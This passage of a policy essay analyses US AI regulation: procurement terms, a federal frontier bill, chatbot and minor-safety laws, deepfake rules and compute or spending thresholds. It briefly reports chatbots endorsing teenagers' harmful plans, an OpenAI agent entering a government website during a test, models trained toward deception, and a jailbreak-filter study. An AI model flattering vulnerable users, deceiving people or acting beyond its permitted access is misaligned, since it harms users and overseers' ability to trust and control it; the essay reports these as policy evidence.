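Purchasing terms also do little for anyone except the buyer. When Anthropic loosened its restrictions for the military, its commercial customers kept the stricter policy. Similarly, if a state demanded extra safety features, the developer could add them to the state's version only. A private hospital, or a 14-year-old using a chatbot at home, would gain nothing unless the developer found it cheaper to sell one version to everyone. A developer that doesn't sell to governments can ignore the terms. So can one that gives away its model's weights, because an agency that downloads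 them for free may have no contract with the developer.

A buyer's leverage also depends on the size of the purchase. The Pentagon had $200 million to offer and still didn't get everything it wanted. A state agency with a $300,000 contract has far less to bargain with, although a large developer may agree to supply test results it has already produced for other customers.

The Anthropic dispute raises a different objection to relying on procurement for safety, because the government was using its purchasing power to remove restrictions that the developer considered necessary. A statute that requires safety testing applies whatever the government wants to buy that year, whereas a purchasing policy reflects the buyer's priorities. A military buyer, for example, may care more that a model obeys than that it refuses dangerous requests.

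### Would section 8(l) limit federal purchases?

The July bill in the U.S. House of Representatives might also restrict the government as a buyer. Section 8(l) would make emergency orders from the Secretary of Commerce the "exclusive means" by which any federal official, including the president, could limit a developer's development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. It covers any action with that "purpose or effect," and the developer could sue to block one taken without such an order. Section 8(l) applies only to federal officials, so it would not affect state purchases.

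Whether refusing to buy a model counts as limiting its deployment is an open question. Consider three decisions that the Department of Energy might make after its scientists found that a model gave dangerous help with nerve agents:

1. **It stops using the model.** This is probably allowed. The bill defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, and the developer can still offer the model to everyone, including the department.
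2. **It bans its contractors from using the model in their work for the department.** The developer has a better argument here, because the ban closes off customers who might want the product. The department would answer that it is only setting terms for work it pays for.
3. **It refuses to buy the model unless the developer disables the chemistry features for all customers.** This is the most likely to be blocked. The bill covers "conditioning" a deployment, and the department would be trying to control sales to other people.

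The distinction in *Boston Harbor* and *Gould* supports this ranking, although those cases did not interpret anything like section 8(l). The department acts as an ordinary customer in the first decision and much more like a regulator in the third. A broader reading would also produce an odd result, since an agency might have to keep paying for a model that its own experts considered imminently dangerous until the Secretary of Commerce agreed with them.

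Section 9 of the bill expressly protects purchasing by state governments, but section 8(l) has no similar exception for federal agencies. A developer would argue that Congress would have included one if it had wanted to protect federal purchasing decisions.

Section 8(l) would probably not have helped Anthropic, because the Pentagon's stated concern was that Claude might refuse to work, not that it might cause a catastrophe. Other agencies could also avoid the section by citing price or reliability. But the bill covers any action taken "in substantial part" because of catastrophic risk, so a developer could try to prove that the stated reason was not the real one.

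## Why do rules for particular uses, audiences and kinds of content stay separate?

Purchasing terms protect a government as a customer. Patients, job applicants and teenagers depend on laws that apply when a company uses AI in a certain setting, offers it to a certain audience, or publishes a certain kind of content. None of the laws in the table has a compute threshold.

| Law | Trigger | Who is bound | Main duties | Who enforces it |
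| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Federal medical device law | A product is intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease | Manufacturer | Show that the device is safe and effective; report serious malfunctions | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) |
| Colorado's SB 189, from January 2027 | Software materially influences a decision about a job, loan, home or similar matter | Developer and deployer | Documentation; notice, explanation and human review | State attorney general |
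| California's SB 243 | A companion chatbot is available to users, with extra duties for known minors | Operator | Self-harm protocol; disclosures; break reminders | Injured users, by suing |
| Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act, from July 2027 | A conversational service is open to the public, with extra duties for known minors | Operator | Similar duties, plus limits on simulated romance and dependence | State attorney general |
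| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Someone publishes an intimate image without consent | The publisher and online platforms | Don't publish it; remove it within 48 hours of a valid request | Justice Department; FTC |

### Medical devices

Whether software is a medical device depends on what its maker intends it for. The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. The maker of a moderate-risk device usually has to show that the device is about as safe and effective as one already on the market. A high-risk device normally needs clinical evidence of its own. By mid-2025 the agency's public list included more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, most of them for radiology.

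In 2018 the FDA authorized IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for eye damage caused by diabetes and gives a result without a specialist. Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) reported the trial behind that decision. They tested the system on 819 patients at ten primary care sites and compared its results with those of expert graders. It detected 87.2% of the patients with the disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it, above the minimums of 85% and 82.5% set in advance.

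Even if those two rates stay the same, the share of positive results that are wrong depends on how common the disease is among a clinic's patients. Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 patients and 100 have the disease. The system finds 87 of them and raises about 84 false alarms, so nearly half of its positive results are wrong. If 400 of the 1,000 had the disease, it would find 349 and raise 56 false alarms, and about one positive result in seven would be wrong. A regulator therefore needs to know who the patients are and what happens after a positive result. A false alarm that leads to surgery does more harm than one that leads to an extra eye examination.

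A model can also perform worse in a hospital than its developer's tests suggested. Wong and colleagues (2021) checked a sepsis warning tool from Epic, a medical records company, against 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. It missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients. Finding this problem required comparing the tool's alerts with what happened to the patients. The tool was a simple statistical model, and a hospital could not have found the problem from its size or its score on a general knowledge test.

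The FDA also regulates how manufacturers change their models. A manufacturer can submit a plan that describes future updates, including retraining, and how it will test them. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those updates without asking for permission each time.

The intended-use test leaves a gap for general chatbots. A chatbot sold for diagnosing skin cancer is a medical device. But if a company sells the same model as a general assistant and tells users not to rely on it for medical advice, it has a good argument that the chatbot isn't a device, even if many people send it pictures of moles. Congress has also exempted some software that advises doctors, as long as it doesn't analyze medical images and the doctor can independently review the basis for its recommendation.

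### Jobs, loans and housing

Colorado first tried to regulate AI in important decisions in 2024, with a law on "high-risk" systems. That law would have required companies using such systems to have risk-management programs, according to the law firm Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*. It would also have imposed a duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The replacement law has no such duty, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026).

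Colorado's 2024 AI law never took effect. A federal court blocked its enforcement on April 27, 2026, while a legal challenge continued (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 189, on May 14. It is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, though the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warned that xAI's pending lawsuit could delay it.

SB 189 covers software that processes personal data and materially influences a decision about someone's education, employment, housing, finances, insurance, health care or public benefits. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) sets out the duties. Suppose a landlord uses a screening program and rejects an applicant. The program's developer must already have told the landlord the program's purpose, the categories of data it was trained on, its known limitations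 and how a person should review its results. The landlord must tell applicants about the program when they encounter it and, within 30 days of the rejection, explain in plain language what part it played. The applicant can then correct wrong data and ask for a human to reconsider.

Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and until 2030 the office must first give a company 60 days to fix any violation that can be fixed. An applicant who suspects discrimination can still sue under existing civil rights law, and SB 189 sets out how courts should divide fault between developer and deployer.

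The new law, SB 189, gives people more information but makes companies responsible for less. A landlord could send every notice on time and still use a program that rejects qualified Black applicants more often than qualified white ones. SB 189 alone would not make that unlawful, whereas the 2024 law was meant to require companies to check for such disparities before anyone complained.

Older federal laws fill some of the gap. A lender that refuses credit must give specific reasons, and saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The lender therefore can't use a model whose results it can't explain. Discrimination law can also apply to a software vendor as well as its customer. In 2024, a federal judge ruled that job applicants could sue Workday, whose software screens applications, on the theory that it acts as an agent of the employers that use it.

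Measuring discrimination in hiring requires a different comparison from the one in the eye-disease trial. If a program advances 60 of 100 men and 36 of 100 women, women's selection rate is 60% of men's. Guidelines that federal agencies adopted in 1978 treated a ratio below 80% as a warning sign. The employer may still be able to show that the program tests something the job requires, and judging that claim takes knowledge of the job. Enforcement by specialist agencies also depends on who runs them. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to stop giving priority to cases based only on differences in outcomes like this one.

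### Companion chatbots and minors

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, applies to chatbots that give humanlike responses and can meet "a user's social needs," including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. It exempts bots used only for customer service. A general assistant such as ChatGPT may well be covered, since people can use it as a friend even if the developer built it for office work.

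The operator, meaning whoever makes the service available, must have a protocol to keep the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm and to refer users in danger to a crisis service. If an operator knows a user is a minor, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025) also requires it to say that the chatbot is AI, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit pictures. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they made. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation.

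On September 10, 2026, California Governor Newsom signed 13 bills on children's online safety, including one that limits teenagers' interactions with chatbots, according to MLex's *Calif. restricts chatbots, bans teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026). That bill is probably SB 1119, which the Assembly passed on August 31 and which would amend the section of SB 243 containing most of the duties described above.

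Idaho's law takes effect in July 2027 and regulates the relationship itself more strictly. For minors, operators must take reasonable measures to prevent romantic innuendo, simulated emotional dependence, and claims that the service is human or sentient. They also may not give minors points or similar rewards at unpredictable intervals to keep them engaged. But the penalties are weaker than California's. The Idaho Legislature's *Conversational AI Safety Act* (2026) does not let families sue under it, and it caps civil penalties at $500,000 per operator unless actual damages are higher. A large company would reach that cap after 500 violations.

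Many other states have passed similar laws, including twelve in the first half of 2026, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). The details vary, but a company can sometimes comply everywhere by following the strictest version. For instance, *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) lists hourly disclosures to minors in Georgia and Washington, and a company that reminds every minor hourly would also meet Idaho's three-hour rule.

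The extra duties in the California and Idaho laws apply only when the operator knows that a user is a minor or, in Idaho, has "reasonable certainty" of it. If a 14-year-old enters a false birth date and gives no other sign of being young, those duties may never apply.

The federal GUARD Act would address this by requiring companies to verify ages and keep everyone under 18 away from AI companions. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri introduced it in October 2025 with 19 cosponsors from both parties. The Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on April 30, 2026 (Senator Hawley's office, *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). It went on the Senate calendar in May but has not become law.

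The original bill would have required accounts and age checks for all chatbots. The committee's version of the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2025) would require them only for companion chatbots, but it would still freeze every existing companion account until the user proved they were an adult. The committee also raised the maximum fine from $100,000 to $250,000 for knowingly or recklessly offering the public a chatbot that engages minors in sexual conduct or pushes them toward suicide or violence.

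Neither of two broader bills has passed both chambers. The Senate's Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) would give social media platforms a duty of care to prevent certain harms to minors, such as eating disorders and depression. The House passed the KIDS Act by 267 to 117 on June 29. Instead of a duty of care, it would require platforms to have "reasonable policies", and it would also require parental controls for chatbots, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). A Senate committee later approved four child-safety bills. Just before the fall recess, Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky blocked an attempt to pass KOSA by unanimous consent. Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026) reported that members of both chambers treat the duty of care as a red line. All of these bills lapse in January unless Congress passes them first.

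Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, objects that the KIDS Act would push platforms toward checking driver's licenses or scanning faces to verify users' ages, even though it doesn't explicitly require this. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) favors parental controls and safeguards against documented harms over age verification and blanket bans.

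### How strong is the evidence of harm to minors?

A spring 2025 survey of 1,060 American teenagers aged 13 to 17, commissioned by the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, found that 72% had tried an AI companion and 52% used one at least a few times a month. About a third of the users had felt uncomfortable with something a companion said or did. However, the survey defined companions broadly, and feeling uncomfortable is much less serious than being harmed.

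Tests with invented teenagers show how chatbots respond in difficult conversations. The psychiatrist Clark (2025) played three troubled adolescents in conversations with ten therapy and companion bots. Clark presented each bot with six bad ideas, such as a depressed girl's plan to stay in her room for a month. The bots endorsed 19 of the 60 proposals, or 32%, and none of the ten opposed all six. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (2025), a campaign group, sent 60 risky prompts to ChatGPT's programming interface 20 times each and judged 53% of the 1,200 answers harmful. That figure is a less reliable guide to what teenagers experience, because the interface does not include every safeguard in the consumer app.

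These tests measure the chatbot's replies, not how they affect the young people who read them. The best-known experiment on how chatbots affect users, by Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), randomly assigned 981 people to different kinds of chatbot and conversation for four weeks. Those who chose to use the chatbot more each day reported more loneliness and less contact with other people. But the researchers did not assign the amount of use, so lonely people may have chosen to talk to the chatbot more. The participants were also adults, and a similar experiment on distressed 14-year-olds would be hard to justify.

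The most serious evidence of harm to minors comes from individual deaths. In Florida, a 14-year-old boy killed himself in February 2024 after months of intense conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother sued Character.AI and Google, and they agreed to settle in January 2026. Parents in California sued OpenAI in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT at length, killed himself. These lawsuits don't establish how many minors chatbots harm or how many they dissuade from hurting themselves.

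The evidence is strong enough to justify crisis referrals and limits on sexual role-play, which have few downsides even if the harm turns out to be rare. It supports keeping all minors away from AI companions less strongly, because nobody has a good estimate of what minors would lose.

### Intimate images, election deepfakes and imitated voices

Content laws usually bind whoever publishes the material. Under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, publishing an intimate image of an adult without consent can bring up to two years in prison, and an image of a minor up to three. The act covers a computer-generated image only if a reasonable person could not tell it from a real one. If the person shown is an adult, prosecutors must also prove that the publisher meant to cause harm or did cause it, and that the image was not a matter of public concern.

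Platforms have had to run a removal process since May 2026. If a student reports a fake nude picture of herself on a social network, the company has 48 hours to take it down and must make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The FTC can penalize a company that fails to do this. The act protects platforms that take something down by mistake in good faith, so a small platform with no lawyers has a strong incentive to delete a reported picture before checking whether it is lawful. Critics worry that people will use the process to remove lawful pictures.

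More than two dozen states regulate deepfakes in election campaigns. Most require a label, and some ban deceptive material close to a vote.

Laws on digital replicas apply whether or not the imitation is sexual or political. Tennessee's 2024 law lets the person imitated sue, and lets record companies sue on behalf of their artists. It also covers anyone who supplies a tool whose primary purpose is making unauthorized imitations, so a three-person company selling cloned voices of country singers could be liable, while the developer of a general-purpose frontier model probably would not be. There is no federal equivalent. On September 30, 2026, Senator Cruz blocked a bill from Senator Blackburn that would have let people sue over AI deepfakes, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026).

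### First Amendment limits

A law that restricts speech because of its content normally has to pass strict scrutiny. The government must show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means of serving it. Few laws survive that test, and political speech gets the strongest protection.

California's law on election deepfakes, AB 2839, banned distributing materially deceptive content about candidates in the 120 days before an election. Christopher Kohls, who had used AI to imitate Kamala Harris's voice in a mock campaign advertisement, sued. The law allowed labeled parody, but the label had to be as large as the largest text in the video, and on Kohls's video it would have filled the screen. Judge John Mendez blocked most of the law in October 2024, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel," and struck it down under the First Amendment in August 2025. He accepted that deepfakes could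 damage elections, but thought the state could rely on narrower remedies and on people answering false speech with true speech.

Laws on intimate images have done better in court. In *People v. Austin* (2019), the Illinois Supreme Court upheld a state ban on sharing private sexual images without consent. It treated the ban as a protection of privacy, like a rule against publishing someone's medical records, and applied a less demanding test. *Austin* involved real photographs. A fake picture reveals no private fact about anyone, so the government may have to defend the computer-generated part of the TAKE IT DOWN Act on other grounds, such as harm to the person's reputation and dignity. The Act's requirements of realism and harm should help that defense.

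Rules for minors raise a similar problem. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children, because the state could not create a new category of speech to which children have no right. But in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to check ages. The GUARD Act's ban on companions would cover many conversations with no sexual content, so opponents would cite the video game case. Courts also have not settled whether a chatbot's replies are protected speech. In May 2025 the judge in the Florida case declined, at that stage of the lawsuit, to hold that they are.

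These objections apply less directly to capability rules. A duty to protect model weights from thieves doesn't restrict anyone's speech. A duty to test whether a model can help make a nerve agent concerns a dangerous ability, not the model's opinions. A requirement to publish a safety plan does compel speech, so a developer could still bring a First Amendment claim, but courts are generally more tolerant of requiring businesses to disclose facts than of banning speech. If a frontier bill also banned election deepfakes, the ban would face the harder constitutional challenge. Most of the rest could survive if a court struck down the ban, but the sponsors would have made the whole bill more controversial for little benefit.

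### A small model and 100,000 women

In 2019 an anonymous programmer released DeepNude, an app that turned a photograph of a clothed woman into a fake nude. The programmer told reporters that the app used an open-source image program and about 10,000 training pictures. He or she withdrew it within days, but copies had already spread.

Sensity (2020), a company that tracks deepfakes, investigated a Telegram bot that used a version of the software. A user sent a picture and received a fake nude, free or for a small payment. By the end of July 2020, users had publicly shared fake nudes of at least 104,852 women. Some of the pictures appeared to show minors. In a poll on the bot's own channels, most users who answered said they were interested in pictures of women they knew.

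No model was close to a frontier threshold at the time. GPT-3, the largest language model of 2020, used about 3 × 10^23 operations, roughly 1/300 of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act, and the image software would have needed a tiny fraction as many. Lowering the threshold enough to cover that software would also cover thousands of students and hobbyists, and would do little about the harm, which came from people choosing to make and share the pictures.

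### Can companies comply without changing the model?

Critics of this separation can point out that some duties reach the developer anyway. Idaho requires operators to prevent a chatbot from simulating emotional dependence. A filter can catch a sentence such as "I can't live without you," but dependence may build up over 300 friendly messages, none of which looks wrong alone. A chatbot's warmth and readiness to agree with people come largely from training, so Bullock's point about retraining is strongest here.

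OpenAI's experience supports part of the argument. After the California lawsuit, the company acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations because parts of the model's safety training might degrade. In October 2025 it reported results for an updated GPT-5, which it had trained with advice from mental health experts. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, 91% of responses met the company's standards, up from 77% before the update. OpenAI wrote both the standards and the test, but the improvement came from changing the model.

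The usual argument for keeping these rules separate is that a company can change its product without changing the model. Character.AI did this in November 2025, when it stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. A break reminder needs only a timer, and crisis referrals and parental controls can also run outside the model. Under SB 243, an operator can block explicit pictures with a separate program that checks each image before the user sees it.

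Filters can be quite effective against clearly defined content. Sharma and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested filters meant mainly to stop Claude from helping with chemical weapons. Of 10,000 computer-written attempts to get around the model's safeguards, 86% succeeded without the filters and 4.4% with them. A similar filter for emotional dependence would probably do worse, because an unhealthy friendship is harder to recognize than a request for a weapon recipe.

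At a large company's scale, even a good filter misses some harmful replies. If minors received ten million replies a day, one in 1,000 was harmful and a filter caught 95% of those, 500 harmful replies would still reach minors each day. The operator might still have complied with the law, because Idaho requires only "reasonable measures".

Software that estimates age from a face is typically wrong by about three years, so an age check that relies on it will mistake some 16-year-olds for adults. A company can reduce that risk by requiring identification from anyone who looks under 25, but then millions of adults must provide it before they can talk to a chatbot.

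On this evidence, companies can meet most of the duties in SB 243 and many of those in Idaho's law without retraining their models. The exceptions concern how a chatbot behaves over a long relationship or in a crisis, which filters can't fully control without training. A stricter law could require much more retraining. California's AB 1064, which Newsom vetoed in October 2025, would have barred companion chatbots for children if they were "foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm, among other things, according to the California Legislature's *Governor's Veto* (2025). Almost any general-purpose model is capable of that under some prompt, and Newsom objected that the bill might amount to a total ban for minors.

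Legislators can also decide who has to find the solution. Under Idaho's law, a model's developer is not liable for violations by another company's public service. A start-up that rents a model and sells it as a virtual girlfriend must therefore add its own safeguards, find a safer model or keep minors out. The Senate committee likewise removed "design" and "develop" from the GUARD Act's two criminal offenses, so that they cover only making a chatbot publicly available. Neither measure gives much protection to a company such as OpenAI or Google when it runs its own chatbot.

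## Does the line between a model and its uses hold up?

Idaho's chatbot law regulates a service offered to the public, but an operator may have to retrain the underlying model to comply with parts of it. Because of overlaps like this, some critics argue that lawmakers have drawn the line in the wrong place. Some would regulate only uses, while others would regulate powerful models, the companies that build them, or a combination of uses, models and companies.

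The line between a model and its uses still works for deciding which company owes which duty, at least when one company trains a model and another puts it to a known use. It is much less useful for judging how dangerous a model is, and it works worst for AI agents and for models whose weights anyone can download.

### Regulate only uses

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups, set out this position early in 2025. In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, Perault (2025) argues that governments have usually punished misuse of a technology rather than regulating its development. If someone attacks a neighbor with a hammer, the law punishes the attacker and doesn't tell toolmakers how to make hammers. Fraud and civil rights violations are already illegal when committed with AI. Perault adds that rules on training favor large companies because they can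 assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to compliance and start-ups can't.

The history is selective, since federal law does regulate how companies make cars, aircraft and medical devices. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a better argument in *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology. A phishing email is an ordinary email with a link in it. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model has no access to when it writes the email. A developer could therefore stop its model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defenses against misuse belong outside the model, for example in email scanners. They allow a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used.

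A law limited to uses has trouble with some harms because they involve no wrongful user. An OpenAI agent entered an Australian government website in June 2026 during an internal company test, so there was no customer to punish. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) similarly argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that if training gives a model a tendency to deceive people, its users will generally be unable to detect it and may be the ones deceived.

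Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that their essay is mainly about misuse, and they acknowledge that its argument applies less strongly to accidents. That defends the essay, but it doesn't justify a law that covers only uses. In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) reaches the modest conclusion that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the product or its setting, and that blanket rules against either are unhelpful.

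Even a16z now proposes some rules for models themselves, in *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*. The roadmap still puts punishing harmful uses first, but it also suggests that a federal office test models for national security risks, including the ability to evade human control. It would have developers of base models disclose facts such as intended uses and the period their training data covers. Less powerful models would be exempt, so a16z's proposal also requires some measure of a model's power.

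### Regulate capable models

Markus Anderljung and colleagues gave an early statement of the opposite view in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They identified three problems:

- Dangerous capabilities can arise unpredictably, and nobody may notice them.
- It is difficult to prevent a model from causing harm once people are using it.
- Frontier models can spread rapidly.

Together, these are a reason to act before release, when the developer is usually the only party able to test the model. The paper proposed risk assessments, scrutiny by outside experts, and deployment rules based on the assessed risk.

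*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives figures that support the third premise. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialized chips, but a single cluster of a few chips can run it. The weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Barnett considers the release of a catastrophically dangerous model almost impossible to reverse. Governments can watch a small number of large data centers far more easily than every computer that might hold a copy.

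Barnett wants governments to keep the option of banning training above a set amount of compute. The frontier bills also rely on the difference between training and running a model, but only to make developers write plans and file reports.

Critics reply that nobody knows in advance which models will be dangerous, so the law measures the computing operations used in training instead. Narayanan and Kapoor say policymakers settled on 10^26 operations "rather arbitrarily," and Ball and Ramakrishnan found no research showing that models above that threshold are especially likely to be catastrophic. Defenders can accept both points and still support the threshold, because it determines which developers must look for danger, and a company knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts. But this defense works only if few dangerous models fall below the threshold.

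### How ability comes apart from training compute

*Beyond Training* (2026) cites research on four ways to build a model with frontier abilities while staying under a training threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, enlarge an existing model, or use more computation when the model runs.

In **distillation**, a closely related technique, a developer trains a small model on a large model's answers. The small model acquires much of the large model's ability without repeating the large model's training. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) describes this as decoupling what a deployed model can do from the original training run.

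Suppose the large model took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, and the small one, trained from scratch on the large one's answers, took 5 × 10^24. The July text of the FRONTIER Act counts a model's own training and any later changes to a "preceding foundation model." The small model is arguably a new model, so only its own training would count, which is one twentieth of the threshold. The EU's AI Act also counts the computation used to generate training data, but that adds only about 10^24 operations if the large model has 500 billion parameters in use and generates a trillion tokens.

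Reinforcement learning causes a different problem. The July bill counts the operations it uses, but an operation spent practicing tasks may add more ability than one spent reading text. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to reason before answering, along with a smaller version, o1-mini. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that o1-mini could outperform many frontier models at coding and math, although its training almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations. They also list questions that a regulator would have to settle before counting anything, such as whether to include the work lost when a training run fails and the developer restarts it from an earlier point.

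Computation at the time of use most clearly breaks the link between a model's training compute and its abilities. A model can reason for longer, or make many attempts and keep the best. Suppose a model finds a working way into a computer system on 5% of its attempts. In 60 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%, with no additional training. *Beyond Training* estimates that an ability requiring 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might require only 10^24 in a model that makes repeated attempts or reasons at length. Its survey of existing thresholds found none that imposes a duty based on this kind of computation.

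Repeated attempts help most when the model can check its own work, as it can by trying the break-in, and much less when each check requires a laboratory experiment. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified answers and on open-ended ones, which fits this pattern. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) also expresses doubt that a model at the level of GPT-4 could make good use of 100,000 times its usual computation.

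That paper suggests keeping the 10^26 threshold and adding a lower one, perhaps 10^24, for models trained to benefit from long reasoning. The lower threshold would cover a great many models, including the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which can run on a good laptop.

### A model just under the threshold

Even a developer that uses none of these techniques deliberately will need less compute each year to reach the same ability, because algorithms and data improve. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast this happens. They combined 1,324 test results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single ability score for each model, then fitted this relationship:

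C = k × ln(F) + b

C is the ability score, F is the number of training operations, and k measures how much extra compute helps. The last term, b, measures the quality of the algorithms. If b rises by Δb in a year, the number of operations needed to reach the same C falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). Ho and colleagues estimated k at 0.168 and Δb at 0.297, which gives a factor of e^1.77, or about 6.

The estimate is rough. Its value for k comes from only three families of Llama models, its plausible range runs from no improvement to a factor of 50, and it leaves out distilled models. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated a factor of about 3 from the falling prices of open models, adjusted for cheaper hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares that figure with two others and finds that all three imply a halving every six to eight months. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress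 Might Actually be 60× per Year* is at the high end. It looked at the cheapest model to reach each level of ability, which probably gives more weight to distillation.

Suppose a developer trains a model in December 2026 with 9 × 10^25 operations, 10% below the federal threshold in the July bill. The table shows what that amount is equivalent to under each estimate, assuming the trend continued through 2026.

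| Yearly fall in compute needed | Operations needed in December 2025 for the same ability | Operations needed in December 2026 to match a 10^26 model from a year earlier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 times (*The Price of Progress*) | 2.7 × 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| 6 times (Ho and colleagues) | 5.4 × 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 60 times (MIRI) | 5.4 × 10^27 | 1.7 × 10^24 |

On the middle estimate, the new model is as capable as a model from a year earlier that would have been more than five times over the threshold. Even on the lowest estimate, last year's equivalent would have been well over the threshold. Yet the bill would impose no duties on the developer for the new model.

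Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also finds that the required training compute falls severalfold each year, but warns against trusting the specific numbers. Developers may not benefit equally, either. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that two innovations could account for most of the gains between 2017 and 2023, and that both helped more at larger scales. If that is still true, a company training a model with just under 10^26 operations gets most of the benefit, while a small laboratory using a thousandth as much compute gets less.

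How much this matters depends on the purpose of the law. The threshold works fairly well if Congress wants to learn about new dangers from the companies that encounter them first, because the leading developers keep increasing their training compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the most powerful new models to pass any threshold lawmakers set today. But it works badly as a way to require safeguards on every model that can help build a weapon. Once one company's model has that ability, other companies can match it below the threshold a year or two later, and the July bill would let the regulator raise the threshold but not lower it.

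### Regulate the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would place duties on companies instead. They argue first that many serious risks come from how a firm behaves rather than from any one model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. It might also combine two models that are fairly safe on their own, such as a capable agent with no dangerous biological knowledge and a weaker model that has some.

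The other premise, a practical one, is that companies change more slowly than models do, so a rule about companies should need fewer updates. A sample clause in the paper would cover any developer that had spent more than $1 billion on research into advanced general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or planned to spend that much in the current one. The developer would then report regularly on any new capabilities it had found, and nobody would have to argue about whether an updated chatbot was a new model.

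Ball and Ramakrishnan consider two objections. The first is that a company might split itself into ten subsidiaries that each spend $200 million. They reply that banking and labor law already have tests for treating related firms as one, and the July bill also counts a developer's affiliates. The second, more worrying objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to firms that spend far less. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the largest developers would still need special rules then, but admit they have no very good answer for everyone else.

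That second objection is serious, because efficiency gains erode a spending threshold too. If reaching a certain level of ability costs $600 million in training this year and the required compute falls sixfold, a follower can reach it next year for about $100 million, even if chips get no cheaper. Spending by the leading developers has also grown so fast that a $1 billion threshold no longer covers only the leaders. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic paid almost $10 billion for computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, or about $1 billion every nine days, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

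Accounting would also cause disputes. The July bill counts money spent on developing, training, securing and evaluating AI, but companies use many of the same chips to serve customers. A developer with a $1.5 billion data center could assign 60% of the cost to serving customers, leaving $600 million in development spending, below the bill's $1 billion threshold for a large developer. Still, auditors have long experience allocating shared costs and almost none counting training operations.

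The July bill combines the two approaches by varying a frontier developer's duties according to its revenue and spending. Ball and Ramakrishnan call this general kind of mixture a sensible intermediate step. Its main weakness is that both tests can miss a developer that catches up to the frontier with fewer resources.

### Why not measure ability directly?

A law could drop these stand-ins and cover any model that scores above a certain level on tests. Ho and colleagues' method shows how that might work. They give each model an ability score C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and predict the model's result as σ(α(C − D)), where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should get 50%. If its ability is one unit higher than the difficulty and the slope is 2, it should get 88%. On this scale, the original GPT-4 scored 1.60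 and GPT-5 scored 2.65.

A single score can hide the ability that matters for safety. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score on Epoch's capabilities index, which uses a version of this method, but did not lead in software engineering. A regulator worried about hacking would care more about software skill than the overall score. A separate test for each danger would solve this problem, but someone would have to keep writing harder tests. Results also depend on how much computation the tester lets the model use.

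Timing is a bigger problem. A developer can't know a model's score until it has at least partly trained the model, and by then thieves may already have a reason to steal the weights. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that if a bad result triggered regulation, developers would have a reason not to look for one. A company could skip a test it expected its model to fail, or run it carelessly.

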